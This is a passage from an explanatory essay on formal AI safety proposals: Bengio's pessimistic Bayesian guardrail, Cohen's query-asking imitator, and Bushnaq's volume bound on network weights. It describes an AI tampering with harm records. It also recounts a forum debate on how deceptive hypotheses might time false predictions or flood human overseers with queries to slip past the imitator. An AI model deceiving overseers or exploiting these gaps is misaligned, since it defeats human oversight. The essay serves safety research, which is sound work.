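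Bengio and colleagues apply this to faulty records of harm. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, more data won't favour either theory. If an AI tampers with the records, the new data will favour the second theory, which is wrong. But with a small enough α, both theories are probably still in the set before the first tampering. If the correct theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the tampering.

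They tested both guardrails in a simple game. At each of up to 25 steps, an agent chooses one of ten actions with uncertain rewards, and a reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game. The 1,024 theories about the rewards had equal prior weights. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the harm estimates of all the theories.

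A 99% guarantee in this game requires α to be below about 0.00001. Larger values still often gave a high enough estimate, much more often than the theorem promises. But for actions that would cause an explosion half the time, a large α usually led to an underestimate. The good overall results came from less dangerous actions, so they are a poor guide to how well the guardrail handles the dangerous actions it is meant for.

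Even a perfect harm estimate limits the risk of only one action at a time. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions is 93%.

### A missing or tiny correct hypothesis

Both the imitator and the guardrail depend on realizability, the assumption that the correct hypothesis has some prior weight. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic, because any computational model of a person will differ from the person. Without a correct hypothesis, all the kept theories could wrongly predict that an action is safe.

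Bengio and colleagues point out that with independent data, the posterior will still concentrate on the theories closest to the truth. But "closest" here means best at predicting ordinary observations, and a theory could predict those very well and still be wrong about a rare disaster. Cohen and colleagues suggest that if the best available model of the demonstrator seldom causes some bad event, the imitator will plausibly seldom cause it too, but they haven't proved this.

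Developers also have to guess w to choose α. Suppose they believe that w is one in a million and set α to one in a hundred million, but w is really one in a trillion. Then α/w is 10,000, and the guarantee that the correct hypothesis stays in the set is worthless. They could not detect this error from the formula. A much smaller α is safer but leads to more questions or more rejected actions.

If the correct model has a small prior weight w, training on the demonstrator's actions before letting the imitator act can raise that weight. If half of the surviving weight belongs to models that confidently predict the wrong action, one observation nearly doubles the weight of the correct model. Twenty such observations would raise it from one in a million to near certainty. The weight stops rising when the remaining models all predict the same ordinary actions, and those models would include deceptive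 ones.

Computation is another obstacle. The two experiments involved about half a million models and 1,024 theories, few enough for a computer to calculate every posterior weight. A realistic prior would have far too many hypotheses for that. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate the posterior and to search for pessimistic theories. But an estimate can be wrong, and an agent seeking high reward might learn to exploit the errors.

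These methods also still need information about what is good or harmful. The imitator gets it from the demonstrator, and would copy any harmful actions the demonstrator takes. The guardrail needs data about harm or a specification of it, and Bengio and colleagues leave the source of those data to future work. Providing this information is less demanding than describing every misaligned hypothesis, but it still requires describing what people want to avoid.

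### Can a deceptive hypothesis defeat the imitator?

A long online discussion of the imitator was titled *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Inner alignment concerns the risk that training selects a model with its own aims. In this setting, a deceptive model would predict the demonstrator perfectly until a false prediction could do great damage.

Evan Hubinger asked whether deceptive models could cooperate by all matching the correct model until it dropped out of the kept set, then all making the same false prediction. The theorem about α rules this out, except with a small probability. Waiting doesn't help the deceptive models, because matching the correct model's predictions leaves the odds between them unchanged.

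Deception can force the imitator to make a very large number of queries, however. One commenter described N equally plausible models, of which one is correct, and N dangerous decisions. On each decision, N − 1 models give the same output and one gives a different output. Usually the model that differs is wrong, but on one decision it is the correct model, and following the others would cause a catastrophe. The imitator can't identify that decision in advance, so it has to query all of them. The number of queries therefore grows like 1/w, and the commenter thought w for a model of a person was probably below 2^(−10^14). Michael Cohen agreed about the growth and added that the paper's bound was worse.

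Cohen replied that most models would soon make mistakes about ordinary matters, and ordinary observations would quickly eliminate them. After that, the number of questions would depend on the total weight of the deceptive models divided by the weight of the correct one. Cohen and the commenter disagreed about the likely size of this ratio. The commenter pointed out that in a model with a trillion bits, the correct version could easily need 100 bits more than a deceptive one. The ratio would then be around 2^100, which would require far more questions than anyone could answer.

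Cohen's best guess was that deceptive models need more bits. A deceptive model has to predict what the demonstrator would do and also decide when to deviate, so the part that makes the prediction should need fewer bits than the whole model. The commenter answered that a part can need more bits than the whole. For example, a short program can generate a much longer one and then run it, and a model of a person might be compressible in this way. This is a sound objection to the general rule, but it doesn't show that deceptive models need fewer bits.

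Cohen and the commenter also disagreed about timing. If many deceptive models make their false predictions at the same moment, one question exposes them all. Spreading the predictions out would try the operators' patience more, but Cohen argued that no individual model gains from this, since it would help the others at its own expense. The commenter replied that choosing the same few best moments is a mistake if the operators are sure to ask then. A billion capable models could use a billion different opportunities, and operators willing to answer fewer than a billion questions would have to leave some opportunities uncovered. If they tired of answering and raised α, they would also lose the guarantee.

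Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a cheaper method for a demonstrator who never acts randomly and has two possible actions. Let m be an upper limit on the total prior weight of misaligned hypotheses. The learner acts if the surviving hypotheses that favour one action outweigh the others by more than m, or if they all agree. Otherwise it asks. While the surviving weight is much larger than m, each question removes about half of it. After that, each question removes at least one hypothesis with weight w or more, so the total number of questions is roughly

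log(1/m) + m/w.

If m is a thousand times w, this means about a thousand questions, which may be acceptable. But the method needs an upper limit on the weight of misaligned hypotheses, and the prior and training data alone can't provide one. Kosoy also noted that the safety argument has a gap, since a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a different harmless hypothesis.

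Asking for help may not always be safe either. The commenter worried that many AI systems people depended on could all stop and wait for answers at the same time.

Hubinger's main objection was that developers train networks with SGD, which produces one network instead of a ranked set of hypotheses. Kosoy suggested training a population of networks from different starting points and checking whether they agree, or using the Gaussian process to measure uncertainty. Hubinger thought that networks from the same training process would probably make similar mistakes, so the system might not ask when it should.

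### Carrying the bound over to network weights

The imitator and the guardrail need a list of hypotheses that each have some prior weight, so applying them to a network would require rounding its parameters. For Pythia 31M at 16 bits per parameter, a uniform prior would give each setting of the parameters a prior weight of 2^−496,000,000, and α would have to be smaller still. Counting all the settings that compute the same function as one hypothesis would give a larger w, but nobody knows how much larger.

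The mixture bound is easier to adapt. *From SLT to AIT*, a post by Bushnaq written at the AI company Goodfire, replaces the weight of one hypothesis with the volume of a region. Choose any reference network and a tolerance ε. Let V(ε) be the prior volume of all weight settings whose log-probabilities differ from the reference network's by at most ε on every possible input. Each of these settings loses at most nε more than the reference network over n predictions. The same argument as before then gives

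total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of the reference network + nε + ln(1/V(ε)).

This holds for any sequence of inputs, including inputs unlike anything in training. The reference can be whichever network gives the lowest limit, so it doesn't have to be perfect. A smaller ε reduces the second term but increases the third, because fewer settings match the reference that closely. With a million predictions and ε = 0.001 nats, the second term is 1,000 nats.

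Weights must meet a stricter condition to count towards V(ε) than towards the volumes in singular learning theory, which require only a low average loss on the training distribution. For example, the weights for always-blank pixels don't affect that average, but they do restrict V(ε) because the pixels might be lit later. If V(ε) shrinks like a power of ε, the exponent should be at least as large as the learning coefficient, according to a later version of *From SLT to AIT*. How much larger is an open question, and the answer would indicate how much looser the bound becomes when it has to guarantee good predictions on unfamiliar inputs. If some inputs can never occur, leaving them out of the definition of V(ε) may increase it and tighten the bound.

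The volume estimate for Pythia 31M is equivalent to 829 million nats, which shows roughly how loose the bound could be. If the third term were that large, the mixture could give the actual outcome a probability of one in a million about 60 million times and still be within the bound. The true figure may be much lower, but requiring a match on every possible input, instead of similar average behaviour on a few passages of text, could raise it again.

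The post also discusses whether a prior over network weights favours short programs, as a prior over programs does. Bushnaq expects that a computer program can imitate Bayesian learning on a network if it includes a description of the network's architecture. The reverse is probably false for some architectures. Bushnaq tried to prove it for transformers that write out their reasoning, but it was hard to ensure that unused weights would not affect the computation, whatever their values. If they do affect it, a function with a short program might still have a very small prior volume, and the bound for it would be weak.
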